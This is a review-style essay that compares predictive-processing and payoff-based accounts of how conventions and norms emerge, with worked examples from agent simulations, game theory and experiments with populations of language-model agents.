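Agents in a larger population can also reduce their uncertainty by avoiding others who cause it. Kastel and colleagues simulated this with 50 agents and two competing ideas, a "red" one that represents the status quo and a "blue" alternative. At the start, 49 agents supported red to varying degrees. The remaining agent, called the rogue, supported blue and could not be persuaded otherwise. Every day each agent chose someone to visit, and the two told each other how strongly they supported the idea. They also showed whether they felt good or bad, and over time learned to associate each idea with a feeling.

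After a conversation, an agent combines its old belief with both of the claims it has just heard, including its own:

new belief ∝ old belief × (own claim)^a × (other's claim)^b

Here a and b are the precisions that the agent gives to its own claim and to its partner's. Suppose the agent gives blue a probability of 0.2 and says so, and its partner claims 0.9. With a = 0.5 and b = 1, the agent's probability for blue rises to about 0.53. If b is 0.2 instead, it falls to about 0.16. The agent becomes more confident in red in the second case because it gives more weight to its own claim than to its partner's.

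The simulated conversations between two agents followed the same pattern. The agents' beliefs converged within 18 exchanges when both gave high precision to what they heard, but each kept its own view when both gave it low precision. Kastel and colleagues treat this convergence as a form of the generalised synchrony that Friston and Frith found in birds.

An agent chooses whom to visit by comparing what it expects each of the others to say with what it would like to hear, and it prefers a close match. The researchers made this confirmation bias strong in some agents and weak in others. Agents are also meant to be curious about anyone they haven't visited recently, which is represented by a value of 0.1. However, the printed formula adds the 0.1 to a score that agents try to keep low, which would make them less likely to visit those agents.

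In either case, confirmation bias can easily outweigh it. Suppose a supporter of red is considering a visit to an agent who is 90% likely to speak up for blue. If the visitor has a strong bias and wants to hear red 95% of the time, the mismatch is about 2.4 on the same scale. If the bias is mild and the visitor wants to hear red 60% of the time, the mismatch is about 0.55.

The population split into two groups of roughly equal size, and agents in each group came to agree with one another and preferred to talk among themselves. When only 15% of agents had a strong confirmation bias, a majority ended up supporting blue, and when 85% did, a majority stayed with red. (The paper gives the share of strongly biased agents in the evenly split run as 5% in one place and as half in another.) Kastel and colleagues compare the result to the spread of innovations, in which a few early adopters can influence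 everyone else. They also compare the even split to the Brexit vote, which seems too ambitious for a simulation of 50 agents who know only two ideas. The published results show one run for each level of bias. Beliefs in the model also weaken over time without fresh evidence, so a run without the rogue would be a useful comparison.

Kastel and colleagues describe the outcome as a joint minimisation of uncertainty. Each agent ends up in company it can predict, as Theriault and colleagues expected of people who avoid strangers. But the split depends heavily on a prior preference for hearing one's own opinion, which the researchers built into the agents. An agent that selected partners only for predictability would have no reason to avoid one who always disagreed. The agents' honesty is also built in, because their statements come from their beliefs and habits, with some random variation. The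 groups and their final sizes, however, emerge from the agents' choices.

The simulation shows that opinions can be predictable within groups without the whole population sharing a standard. Knowing only an agent's group would be enough to predict its opinion well, but without that information, the opinion of a randomly chosen agent in an evenly split population would have one bit of uncertainty.

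### The naming game

Kastel and colleagues' agents understand each other's claims from the start, whereas people in a real population first have to agree on what their words mean. Researchers have used naming games to study how this might happen. In these games, agents take turns naming objects, and in most versions they find out whether they have understood each other. Children seldom get this explicit feedback when they learn words. *Emergent Communication through Metropolis-Hastings Naming Game with Deep Generative Models* (Taniguchi, Yoshida and colleagues, 2022) replaces the feedback with joint attention, meaning that both agents know they are looking at the same object.

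Two agents see the same set of objects from different angles. Each has its own generative model, which divides what it sees into categories and attaches a sign to each category. A round has four steps:

1. **Perceive.** Both agents look at an object, and each forms an internal representation of it, z.
2. **Name.** The speaker picks a sign at random, with probabilities that match its own beliefs about which sign fits. The listener then accepts the sign or keeps the one it was using before.
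3. **Learn.** When they have been through all the objects, the listener updates its categories to fit the signs it now uses.
4. **Swap.** The speaker and the listener change places.

The listener accepts the new sign with probability:

r = min( 1, P( z | speaker's sign ) / P( z | listener's sign ) )

Both probabilities come from the listener's own model. Each is the probability that an object with a given name would look to the listener the way this one does.

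Suppose the two are looking at a lemon. The speaker calls it "bo", and the listener has been calling it "wa". In the listener's model, a "bo" would look like this with probability 0.1 and a "wa" with probability 0.4. The ratio is 0.1/0.4, so the listener adopts "bo" one time in four. If the names were swapped, the ratio would be 4 and the listener would always accept "wa". The listener therefore always accepts a name that fits its model better, and sometimes accepts one that fits worse.

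### In what sense the pair performs Bayesian inference

The acceptance rule comes from the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, a standard method for drawing samples from a probability distribution that is hard to calculate directly. The algorithm repeatedly proposes a new value and accepts or rejects it according to a ratio. If the ratio is right, the long-run frequency of each value matches its probability.

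The distribution of interest here is the one that a single observer would hold after seeing the lemon from both angles. Call the speaker's representation z₁ and the listener's z₂. For a sign w, that observer's belief would be:

P( w | z₁, z₂ ) ∝ P( w | z₁ ) × P( z₂ | w )

The speaker knows only the first factor and the listener knows only the second. The game still works because the speaker proposes signs in proportion to the first factor. The speaker's probabilities therefore appear in both the target distribution and the proposal, and they cancel in the full Metropolis–Hastings ratio. This leaves the listener's ratio, r, which the listener can calculate alone.

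We can check this by completing the lemon example. Suppose the speaker thinks "bo" fits with probability 0.7 and "wa" with probability 0.3. Someone who combined the speaker's and listener's views would score "bo" at 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.07 and "wa" at 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12, giving "wa" a probability of about 63%. In the game, a listener using "wa" switches to "bo" with probability 0.7 × 0.25 = 0.175 per round, and a listener using "bo" switches to "wa" with probability 0.3 × 1 = 0.3. Over many rounds, the listener therefore uses "wa" 0.3/(0.3 + 0.175) of the time, which is also about 63%.

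The pair performs Bayesian inference in the sense that signs come up as often as they would if one mind had all the evidence, although neither agent does. Taniguchi and colleagues prove this for the whole game, including the agents' categories and representations. When they use neural networks to process images, some of the steps are only approximate.

They tested the game on 10,000 images of handwritten digits, which one agent saw rotated by 45 degrees, and on 2,350 pictures of ten kinds of fruit and vegetables. The agents had ten signs and no labels. In the table, "accuracy" measures how well an agent's categories match the real ones, and "agreement" measures how closely the two agents' use of signs matches. For both, 1 is a perfect score and 0 is about what chance would produce.

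| | Accuracy on digits (each agent) | Agreement on digits | Accuracy on fruit (each agent) | Agreement on fruit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naming game | 0.78, 0.78 | 0.91 | 0.76, 0.77 | 0.92 |
| Listener accepts every sign | 0.68, 0.65 | 0.81 | 0.52, 0.50 | 0.58 |
| No communication | 0.65, 0.68 | 0.04 | 0.64, 0.65 | −0.08 |
| One system with both views | 0.81 | – | 0.74 | – |

Communicating made each agent better at telling the objects apart, almost as good as a system that had both sets of images. The agents that accepted every sign did much worse. When the objects were fruit, their categories were less accurate than those of agents that never communicated, because each had to adopt the other's mistakes. They also agreed with each other less than agents that could reject signs, which is a problem for any theory in which people coordinate simply by doing what others expect.

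The model assumes joint attention and honesty. A speaker that tried to mislead would propose signs in proportions that didn't match its beliefs, and the terms that cancel in the proof would no longer cancel. The model also gives the agents the same design and exactly as many signs as there are categories to name. The agents develop the link between signs and categories through their interactions, and their categories improve. The link is arbitrary, as in a convention, because any other assignment of the ten signs would have worked as well. But Lewis's definition of a convention also requires that people prefer to conform when others do. These agents have no such preference, and a listener adopts a sign because it fits what the listener sees.

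For the same reason, the game is weaker evidence for the mutual account than it may appear. Neither agent tries to be understood or to make itself predictable. Taniguchi and colleagues also note that the proof holds without turn-taking, so one agent could do all the talking while the other does all the adjusting.

### From a pair to a language

*Recursive Metropolis-Hastings Naming Game* (Inukai, Taniguchi and colleagues, 2023) extends the game to any number of agents. It shows that the larger game still approximates Bayesian inference about a sign that all the agents share, and tests the game on synthetic data and real images.

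The collective predictive coding hypothesis applies this idea to human beings. Predictive coding is the theory that a brain forms representations by learning to predict what it senses. Taniguchi and colleagues suggest that societies do something similar when they form a language, because a shared vocabulary combines the partial observations of everyone who uses it. They also describe this as a whole society minimising free energy. The mathematics shows only that a certain way of exchanging signs has the same result as a certain calculation, not that a group that does this is itself an agent.

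The hypothesis also depends on whether people accept and reject words in roughly the way the rule requires. Taniguchi and colleagues describe their view of its role in the origins of language as speculation, and they leave testing the hypothesis to future work. Researchers could test the rule by measuring how well each name fits a participant's categories and checking whether acceptance rises with the ratio. If people accepted a speaker's words because of the speaker's status, they would depart from the rule, and by the logic of the proof their shared vocabulary would reflect the evidence less well.

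### Conforming and creating

Nomura and Horii (2026), in *Social Reality Construction via Active Inference*, make two objections to collective predictive coding. The first is that it assumes one set of representations connects the whole population, which leaves no room for separate groups that see things differently. The second is that its agents only observe the world, whereas people also add to it by making things. In Nomura and Horii's model, each agent has its own representations and can create artefacts.

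An artefact in the model is a point on a plane, but it may help to imagine a pot. An agent represents each pot, o, by a code, z. It also has a social prior, a distribution over the codes it has come to expect from exchanges with its neighbours. At each time step, every agent goes through four stages. First, it makes some new pots and stores them in its memory. Next, it looks at its neighbours' new pots and may keep some in place of pots it already has. It then plays a version of the naming game with each neighbour, and updates its social prior as they compare codes for the same pots. Finally, it adjusts its generative model.

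When it learns, the agent changes its model to minimise free energy:

F = D( q(z | o) ‖ p_social(z) ) − E( ln p(o | z) )

When it creates, it looks for a new pot, o₊, that minimises expected free energy:

G = − D( q(z | o₊) ‖ p_social(z) ) − E( ln p(o₊ | z) )

The second term, which measures how badly the pot fits the agent's own model, is the same for learning and creating. The first term measures how far the agent's code for the pot lies from what its neighbours would lead it to expect, and it has opposite signs in the two. Learning reduces this distance, which pulls the agent towards its group, while creating increases it, which pushes the agent away.

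Suppose a plain pot has a distance of 0.5, an unusual pot has a distance of 2, and both have a misfit of 1. F is 1.5 for the plain pot and 3 for the unusual one, so the unusual pot gives the agent more to learn, and the agent revises its model until its code for the pot looks more ordinary. G is 0.5 for the plain pot and −1 for the unusual one, so an agent deciding what to make prefers the unusual pot. The misfit term is meant to keep the agent from making pots that are too unusual. A bizarre pot with a distance of 3 and a misfit of 10 would have a G of 7, so the agent would not make it.

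In the experiments, however, Nomura and Horii counted only a tenth of the misfit when agents created things. With that weight, the bizarre pot scores −2 and the unusual one −1.9, so the agent would make the bizarre one after all. How adventurous the agents are therefore depends on a weight the researchers chose, and they acknowledge that they did not compare different settings.

An agent also uses G to decide whether to replace one of its own pots with a neighbour's. It always accepts a pot with a lower G and sometimes accepts one with a higher G. With the setting used in the experiments, it would accept a pot whose G was 0.3 higher about 37% of the time.

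The simulation had 14 agents in two clusters of seven, with a few links between the clusters, and ran for 5,000 steps. Nomura and Horii report three findings:

- **Groups formed along the lines of the network.** Agents in the same cluster came to represent the same artefacts in similar ways, and the clusters grew apart. By steps 1,001 to 2,000 they already gave different codes to individual artefacts, but they began to differ in how they related the artefacts to one another only after about step 2,000. The three agents with links to the other cluster stayed in between.
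- **Creating kept representations and artefacts in line with each other.** The researchers measured whether artefacts that were close together in memory also had similar codes. In runs with creation, the score stayed at about 0.65 or above. When agents could not create or exchange artefacts, it fell steadily after step 500. They ran each version five times.
- **Ways of seeing spread differently from things.** Agents went on accepting codes from everyone in their cluster, and in the second half of the run they accepted fewer from outside it. Artefacts passed between a few pairs of agents at a time, and the pairs kept changing. One of the linking agents ended up sharing its creations with the other cluster and no longer with its own.

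The artefacts developed similarly. Until about step 1,500, each cluster's artefacts gathered into a distinct shape. Later, individual agents began to make artefacts outside the range any agent had covered before, and towards the end the clusters' shapes started to dissolve. Nomura and Horii interpret this as agents first conforming and then using the shared structure as a base for exploring.

They also argue that conformity is a side effect of the cycle between learning and creating, because no variable in the model requires an agent to conform. They are right about the variables, but the claim is less clearly true of the objective. The first term of F penalises an agent for departing from its social prior, which the agent builds from its neighbours' codes. A standard model of this kind also has a prior, but it need not come from other agents. Because the researchers chose to derive it from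 the neighbours, agreeing with neighbours is part of learning in their model.

The push towards novelty also comes from the objective. Expected free energy usually includes prior preferences about outcomes, but these agents have none. They don't make pots to carry water or to sell, so the simulation can't show what would happen if a novel design worked badly or a conventional one earned more.

Joint attention and honest exchange are built into the model, as they are in the naming game. The boundary between the two groups comes from the network, which the researchers set in advance and kept fixed. The content of each group's representations and the changing pattern of exchange do emerge. In Bicchieri's terms, though, these shared ways of seeing are not yet social norms, because agents have no beliefs about what their neighbours think they ought to make, and no agent objects to unusual pots.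 Nomura and Horii suggest letting agents move and change their connections in future versions, which would show whether a population with these two opposed objectives still forms groups when the researchers don't divide it beforehand.

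## The rival view: payoffs and sanctions create norms

Nomura and Horii's agents have nothing to gain or lose from the things they make, but most human conventions and norms leave somebody better or worse off. Economists and game theorists usually start from these gains and losses. People want to avoid crashes, fines and bad reputations, so they settle on rules, and once they follow the rules they are easier to predict. On this view, low uncertainty is a result of norms and does not explain why they exist.

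Some evidence about people fits that order. Yuan, Wang and colleagues report in *Decision-Making in Repeated Games* (2025) that players in a repeated game who know little about an opponent quickly fall back on established social norms and assume that the opponent will probably act on principles such as cooperation and trust. The norm already exists, and the players use it to predict what the opponent will do.

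### Expectations matter because coordination pays

Expectations are central to Lewis's theory of convention, but they matter only because they help agents choose the action with the higher payoff. In the restaurant game, A goes wherever B is more likely to be, because A gets a higher payoff if they meet. Now suppose the two stop caring whether they meet, and each gets a payoff of 1 whatever happens. A then has no reason to go to Luigi's, even if A is certain that B will be there.

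In Lewis's account, people repeat what worked last time because they expect others to do the same and they want the result. They might also dislike unpredictability in others for its own sake, but the account explains the convention without that motive.

### How mistakes select a convention

Lewis described what a convention is, and H. Peyton Young's *The Evolution of Conventions* (1993) modelled how a population might reach one without common knowledge. The population keeps a record of its last m plays of a game, and each period goes as follows:

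1. Chance picks one player for each role in the game.
2. Each player looks at a random sample of k plays from the record, and assumes that the partner will act as people in the partner's role did in the sample.
3. Each player chooses the action with the highest average payoff against that sample.
4. With a small probability ε, a player makes a mistake and picks an action at random.
5. The new play enters the record and the oldest one drops out.

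Suppose builders work in pairs, and each brings tools made to either a new or an old system of measurement. These are one builder's payoffs, and the partner's are the mirror image:

| | Partner brings new tools | Partner brings old tools |
|---|---|---|
| You bring new tools | 8 | 0 |
| You bring old tools | 5 | 6 |

A builder does better with new tools only if the chance that the partner brings them is above two thirds. Suppose each builder looks at ten past plays. If everyone has been using the new system, four mistakes can be enough to start a change, because a builder who finds all four in the sample expects a payoff of 4.8 from new tools and 5.4 from old ones. If everyone has been using the old system, a change the other way takes seven mistakes.

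If a builder brings the wrong tools by mistake 1% of the time, the chance of four mistakes in a row is one in 100 million, and the chance of seven is one in 100 trillion. The population will eventually switch in both directions, but it abandons the new system far more readily than the old one. It therefore uses the old system nearly all the time, although everyone would earn more with the new one.

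Young proved that as mistakes become rarer, this kind of game favours the risk-dominant convention. In a symmetric game, that is the choice with the higher average payoff for a player who thinks the partner is equally likely to do either thing. Here that choice is old tools, with an average payoff of 5.5 compared with 4 for new tools.

This is a strong argument for the payoff view. Once everyone uses the same system, partners are almost perfectly predictable whichever system it is, so an agent that wanted only predictability would have no reason to favour either. The payoffs determine which one lasts. Uncertainty still matters in the model, because the old system wins by doing less harm to people who guess wrong about their partners. But how much it matters depends entirely on how much harm a wrong guess does. The long run may be too long to matter, though, since a real population could spend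 centuries with whichever convention it happened to reach first.

### When interests conflict

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, Young's agents would learn to defect, because defecting gives a higher payoff whatever past moves they sample. People will cooperate only if something changes what they want or what they get.

Bicchieri's conditional preferences change what people want. She expresses them by subtracting a penalty from a player's payoff:

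utility = own payoff − k × largest loss that a breach of the norm causes anyone except the person who breaks it

Here k is how much the player cares about the norm. With the payoffs used earlier, someone who defects against a cooperator gets 4 but reduces the other player's payoff from 3 to 0, so the defector's utility is 4 − 3k. The cooperator's is 0 − 3k. Mutual cooperation is still worth 3, and mutual defection is still worth 1 because the norm does not require anyone to cooperate with a defector.

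For a player with k = 2, exploiting a cooperator is worth −2 and being exploited is worth −6. This player cooperates only if the other player is more than about 58% likely to cooperate. Caring more (a higher k) lowers this threshold, but never below 50%. Prediction matters to this player only because of k, and the formula does not explain where k comes from.

Sanctions can produce cooperation without anyone caring about the norm. In this dilemma, defecting always brings 1 more than cooperating, so a fine deters defection if its size times the chance of getting caught is more than 1. With a fine of 5 and a 30% chance of getting caught, a selfish player cooperates whatever the other does. The fine therefore makes everyone's behaviour easy to predict.

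Two people who keep meeting don't need an outside authority to make them cooperate. Robert Aumann showed that players can sustain cooperation with trigger strategies, as Yuan and colleagues recount. Each player cooperates until the other defects, and then retaliates. If the retaliation is permanent, a player who defects gets 4 once and 1 in every later round, instead of the 3 per round from continued cooperation. Defecting therefore gains a player nothing if there is always at least a one-in-three chance of another round. The threat works only if the players expect it, but they care about it because of the payoffs they would lose.

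Punishing people usually requires some sacrifice, and everyone would prefer that somebody else did it. In *Altruistic Punishment in Humans* (2002), Fehr and Gächter let people contribute money to a group project and pay to reduce other members' earnings. Nobody met the same partners again, so punishers could not benefit if the people they punished improved. Many still punished low contributors, and contributions rose. The experiment supports the view that sanctions produce cooperation, but the punishers can't have been motivated by money.

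### Agents that learn to enforce a taboo

In *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents*, Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2022) studied how punishment develops among agents that learned by reinforcement to gather berries in a simulated landscape. One kind of berry was poisonous, but its effects were delayed, so agents found it hard to work out what had harmed them. In some runs, this berry was also taboo. Eating it left a visible mark, and other agents could punish anyone who carried the mark. Punishment came much sooner than the poison's effects, and agents learned to avoid the berry better when it was taboo.

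The researchers then added a second taboo, against a harmless berry. This rule protected nobody, but the agents did better overall with both taboos than with only the useful one. The pointless rule gave them more practice at punishing, and they became better at enforcing the useful rule as well.

The agents experienced enforcement first and learned from it to obey the taboos, as the payoff view predicts. The simulation also shows that sanctions alone can maintain a pointless rule. Theriault and colleagues explain pointless customs by the surprise that breaking them would cause, but these agents avoided the harmless berry because eating it led to punishment. However, the researchers chose the taboos and rewarded agents for punishing violators, so the simulation does not explain where a rule comes from or why anyone would enforce it.

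A later study removed some of this built-in structure. In *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions in decentralized multi-agent settings*, Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues (2023) gave each agent a record of who had punished whom for what, from which it learned to classify behaviour as approved or disapproved. Norms emerged that the researchers had not specified, and some of them helped the group. Prediction is important in this design because an agent has to anticipate what others will condemn, but the designers still built in the motive to punish whatever the group disapproves of.

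Agents built on large language models can also enforce norms by talking. In *Emergence of Social Norms in Generative Agent Societies* (Ren, Cui and colleagues, 2024), a few agents in a simulated town start with their own standards and try to persuade the rest. Every run ended with all the agents accepting some shared standards. One agent, a habitual smoker, gradually accepted a rule against smoking indoors and later reminded another agent who broke it. But Ren and colleagues designed the agents to look for breaches of their standards and consider speaking up about them, so the agents were again disposed to enforce norms from the start.

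### Naming games with language models

Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, used explicit payoffs to study conventions among language-model agents. In each interaction, two randomly chosen agents each picked a letter from a list of ten. Each gained 100 points if they matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Agents choosing at random would lose an average of 35 points per interaction, while agents in consensus would gain 100. Each agent could see its last five interactions and was told to maximise its own points, but was not told that it belonged to a population.

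Groups of 24 agents reached consensus with all four models tested, which dated from 2023 and 2024. With three of the models, this took at most 15 population rounds. The average agent played once or twice per round. Groups of up to 200 agents also reached consensus, as did groups choosing among 26 letters.

The payoffs gave agents a reason to match, but they don't explain which letter agents settled on, because matching on any letter earned the same payoff. Agents still settled on some letters much more often than others, even when agents with no memory chose evenly between them. Flint Ashery and colleagues call this collective bias, and traced how it developed in one model choosing between Q and M. On their first move, agents picked M 50.8% of the time, not significantly different from half. After that, they nearly always repeated their letter if they had matched and switched if they hadn't.

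By the third move, agents no longer treated M and Q alike. An agent that had failed with M and then with Q went back to M 85% of the time, but one that had failed with Q and then with M went back to Q only 45% of the time. Overall, agents now chose M 56% of the time. From then on, they met M more often, matched on it more often and became still more likely to use it.

The researchers also tested how stable a convention was by adding agents that always used the other letter. The share of such agents needed to convert the other agents ranged from 2% (one agent in a population of 48) to 67%, depending on the model and on which letter the population had adopted. Similar experiments with people suggest a threshold of about 25%.

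In one model, a population that had agreed on the weaker letter abandoned it without any stubborn agents. The agents had been predicting one another perfectly and earning the maximum, so neither predictability nor payoff was enough to sustain the convention. In Young's model, occasional departures also eventually overturn a convention, but payoffs determine which way the population tends to go, whereas here the first model's uneven response to its own history determined the direction.

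Barrie and Törnberg objected in 2025 that the models might recognise the game from their training data. When asked, a model identified the set-up as a coordination game and said that the best move after a success was to repeat it. Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli replied (*Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*, 2025) that the models treated the game as one against a single opponent. If every agent had stuck to the first letter that worked, different pairs would have settled on different letters and the population would never have agreed. Models following a memorised script should also not give way to a stubborn minority. This is a good defence of the claim that the consensus emerged from the interactions. But the agents may have learned to repeat successes in training, so it is less clear that this rule owes much to the points.

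A follow-up study, *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2025), measured how models respond to every possible memory in a two-word game and used the results to simulate much larger groups. In large enough populations that reached consensus, the same word always won. Interaction could even reverse an individual preference. Agents based on one Llama model preferred "straight" to "gay" on their first move, but groups of six or more tended to settle on "gay". Both words had the same payoff, so an observer who knew only the payoffs could not have predicted these outcomes.

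### Consensus without a reward

In *When Is Collective Intelligence a Lottery?*, Tanaka (2026) tested the payoff view more directly by running the naming game with no external reward. A speaker named an object, a listener stored the name in its memory, and neither learned whether the name was right. Groups of agents based on GPT-4o and Claude Haiku 4.5 still came to agree on a name.

Tanaka explains this with a simple model in which each agent has a probability for every name. The speaker draws a name at random according to its probabilities, and the listener moves part of the way towards what it heard:

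listener's new belief = (1 − α) × old belief + α × name heard

Suppose everyone is equally likely to say "dog" or "cat", and α is 0.2. A speaker happens to say "dog", so the listener's probability for "dog" rises from 50% to 60%. The listener is then more likely to say "dog" to someone else, and this chance choice can spread. If speakers could transmit their exact probabilities instead of a single word, everyone would hear "50/50" and nothing would change. The population agrees because a word carries less information than the belief behind it, and listeners treat a random choice as evidence.

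In small groups the winner is largely a matter of luck, but large groups amplify slight biases. If h is a small bias in what speakers say and N is the number of agents, the favoured name wins with a probability of about:

1 / (1 + exp(−Nh/α))

Suppose h is 0.01, which raises a speaker's chance of saying "cat" from 50% to 50.25%, and α is 0.5. "Cat" then wins about 54% of the time in a group of 8, and practically always in a group of 800. In the experiments with GPT-4o, the winner likewise varied in groups of 8, and "cat" won consistently in groups of 800.

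These results count against the claim that conventions need payoffs, but they don't support the mutual account either. No agent in Tanaka's model has the goal of reducing its uncertainty or being easy to predict. The agents only learn from what they hear and speak accordingly, which reduces their uncertainty. The language model results are harder to interpret than those from the mathematical model, because training may already have rewarded the language models for continuing patterns they see.

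Two more studies vary which agents talk to each other. *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus* (2026) places 16 agents on eight networks in which each agent has three neighbours. *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (2026) simulates larger groups, using responses measured from four models. The second study keeps the reward for matching, so it can't show whether agents on a network would also agree without that reward.

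### Sanctions as a way to make others predictable

Even if sanctions maintain norms, we still have to explain why people punish when they gain nothing by it. Tison (2025), in *From regularity to normativity*, offers an explanation based on active inference, which treats sanctioning as one way of changing the world to fit a prediction. In the paper's main example, members of a group always take the same path to food, and everyone comes to predict that they will. When somebody goes another way, an observer can reduce the prediction error either by learning that people sometimes do this or by getting the walker back on the path with a frown, a scolding or a blow.

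Whether the observer learns or punishes depends on how firmly they hold the prediction and how readily other people change their behaviour. Young children are still forming their predictions and can do little to change adults, so at first they mostly learn. As they become able to influence others, they start to object when people don't behave as the children have learned to expect.

This account explains why Bob makes Amelia conform to his expectations, which complements Theriault and colleagues' model of why she conforms. It also requires people to do less mind-reading. For example, a newcomer to a restaurant can learn how to behave by watching the other customers, without working out what they think.

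The best evidence that people infer norms from what others do comes from experiments with children. In studies by Schmidt and colleagues, an adult performed an arbitrary but deliberate action with an unfamiliar object, and the children protested when somebody else used the object differently. They protested even after seeing the action only once, but not if it had looked like an accident. In another study, children heard that members of a group commonly listened to a certain kind of music, and disapproved of members who didn't. No one was harmed in these cases, so the children seem to have inferred the norm directly from the behavior.

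A defender of payoffs could reply that children have good reason to treat an adult's deliberate actions as instructions, since adults often know what works and may scold those who ignore them. A single demonstration is also barely a regularity. *From regularity to normativity* answers that children assign high precision to adults' actions, especially in a strange place such as a laboratory, so one action can create a firm prediction. This is possible, but it makes the theory harder to test, because high precision can explain any norm that arises without a regularity.

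The account also has trouble distinguishing norms from intimidation. A school bully who predicts that other children will hand over their lunch money, and hits those who refuse, is also enforcing a predicted regularity. Tison answers that the bully relies on his own strength, whereas people can enforce a norm because many others share the expectation behind it. On this view, the payments would become a norm if enough children came to expect them and enforced them on one another. Bicchieri would also ask whether the children believed that others thought the payments were right, since they might all enforce the payments out of fear of the bully without any of them accepting the practice.

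Some regularities never become norms. Public shootings are more common in the United States than in many other countries, but they are not more acceptable there. *From regularity to normativity* explains this by a conflict with firmer predictions of public safety, while accepting that enough shootings might gradually make people more tolerant of them. But a prediction of safety that survives so much contrary evidence functions like a set point, a target that stays fixed when observations differ from it. The explanation therefore depends heavily on what people need and want, as the payoff view holds.

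Defenders of the predictive view thus concede that social enforcement separates a norm from a mere regularity, and that a group's other needs influence which regularities it enforces. They also concede that humans became so responsive to disapproval partly because this helped their ancestors cooperate. But their view still explains why uninvolved people punish, and why they enforce rules that protect nobody. Köster and colleagues had to supply the reason to punish by rewarding their agents.

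The two views make different predictions about behaviour that is unusual but helpful. If someone in an office starts washing everybody's cups, the payoff view predicts thanks, whereas the predictive account implies at least some pressure to stop. They also differ on harmful violations that become common. If observers punish because they are surprised, as the predictive account implies, they should punish less as they get used to the violation. If they punish to prevent harm, as the payoff view implies, they should continue for as long as punishing is worthwhile. An experiment could test both predictions by varying how common an action is separately from how much harm it does.

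## Is mutual uncertainty reduction more than each agent reducing its own?

Even where prediction explains a norm better than payoffs do, the explanation may not need anything mutual. On the single-agent view, two people who become predictable to each other are each just reducing their own prediction error. Defenders of the mutual account think this leaves something out. They could mean that the two people have an aim other than reducing their own error, or only that two learners learning about each other behave in ways that neither would alone. The second claim is much easier to show than the first.

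### Three objectives

Suppose Amelia and Bob are carrying a sofa down a staircase. Amelia could try to lower her own uncertainty about what Bob will do, Bob's uncertainty about what she will do, or the total of the two. These aims can lead her to act differently. With some invented numbers, in bits:

| What Amelia does | Fall in her uncertainty about Bob | Fall in Bob's uncertainty about her | Fall in the total |
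|---|---|---|---|
| Watches Bob closely | 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Talks each step through with him | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Calls out her own moves without listening | −0.1 | 0.5 | 0.4 |

If Amelia wants to reduce only her own uncertainty, she watches Bob. If she wants to reduce only his, she calls out her moves, even though this makes her slightly worse at predicting him. If she wants to reduce their total uncertainty, she talks each step through with him.

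On the single-agent view, an agent aims only to lower its own uncertainty, but it may still make itself predictable in order to do so. Amelia's conformity in Theriault and colleagues' model is one example, and the leader's signalling in the joint maze is another. In both models, agents that only lower their own uncertainty behave in ways that look mutual.

An agent that wants to predict others does not automatically want to be predictable. Competition shows this most clearly. A poker player tries to lower her own uncertainty about her opponents while raising their uncertainty about her.

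### Two drivers on a narrow road

In cooperative situations, the same behaviour often serves all three aims, but even then the aims may not be enough for coordination. Suppose the same two drivers meet every day on a narrow road. They pass safely if both keep left or both keep right, and otherwise they collide.

Each driver counts the other's choices, starting at one left and one right, so each begins with 1 bit of uncertainty about what the other will do. They choose at random on the first day. After that, each does what the other expects, which is to repeat their own first choice.

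If both go left on the first day, each driver's count becomes two to one, so the estimated probability of left is 2/3, with an entropy of 0.918 bits. If they both keep going left, they pass safely every time, and after eight days the count is nine to one and the entropy is 0.469 bits.

Now suppose one driver goes left and the other right. Each still sees the other do the same thing every day, so the entropy falls exactly as fast, both for each driver and in total. The drivers have become highly predictable to each other, but they collide every day because they haven't coordinated.

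A driver with a preference against collisions would have a reason to change sides, but if both changed on the same day, they would collide again. Suppose instead that each driver keeps one pooled count of the sides everyone takes on this road, including their own choices, and goes to the more common side, choosing at random if the count is tied. This is a very simple agent-neutral model. After a clash, the count is two to two, so both drivers are as uncertain as at the start and choose at random again. They have an even chance of matching each time, and after the first match they both keep to that side.

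| | Entropy after one day | Entropy after eight days | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate counts, first choices match | 0.918 | 0.469 | 0 |
| Separate counts, first choices clash | 0.918 | 0.469 | 8 |
| Pooled count, first choices match | 0.811 | 0.310 | 0 |
| Pooled count, a clash and then a match | 1 | 0.503 | 1 |

After eight days, the drivers who collide every time are less uncertain than the drivers who collided once and then settled on a side. Ranking the pairs from lowest to highest entropy would therefore put the pair that always collides first.

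The drivers with a pooled count coordinate because in their model a clash is a reason for doubt. Neither has to care about the other's uncertainty, so a defender of the single-agent view can accept the result. The difference is in their model, which now assumes that both drivers follow the same practice. Friston and Frith built a similar assumption into their songbirds by giving both the same song.

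The assumption also has to suit the situation. When two drivers meet at a crossing, one should go while the other waits. If both relied on a pooled count showing that cars there usually go, both would enter the junction. They would need a model that includes roles, such as "the car on the right goes first", applied to whichever driver is on the right. Predictability and an agent-neutral model together are enough for coordination only if the model describes a pattern that works for everyone involved.

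### When each agent lowers its own score

The drivers had no payoffs, but in most games what is best for each player may not be best for the group. Ruiz-Serra, Sweeney and Harré (2025), in *Factorised Active Inference for Strategic Multi-Agent Interactions*, tested whether a group's total expected free energy falls when each member tries to lower its own. Their agents play repeated games in which each can cooperate or defect. An agent keeps a separate estimate of how likely each of the others is to cooperate, and doesn't know the others' payoffs. It scores an action u by:

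G(u) = − expected payoff − uncertainty about what everyone will do next − expected change in its own model

As before, lower scores are better. The uncertainty term stands for expected information gain, so the formula rewards curiosity about others. It has no term for being easy to predict.

The agents first played 500 rounds of Chicken, a game in which each player wants to be the only one to defect, but mutual defection is the worst result. In almost every run, they settled into one agent defecting and the rest cooperating. The total score fell with two players and rose with three. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues explain the difference by the share of agents in the worse role, which is half with two players and two thirds with three.

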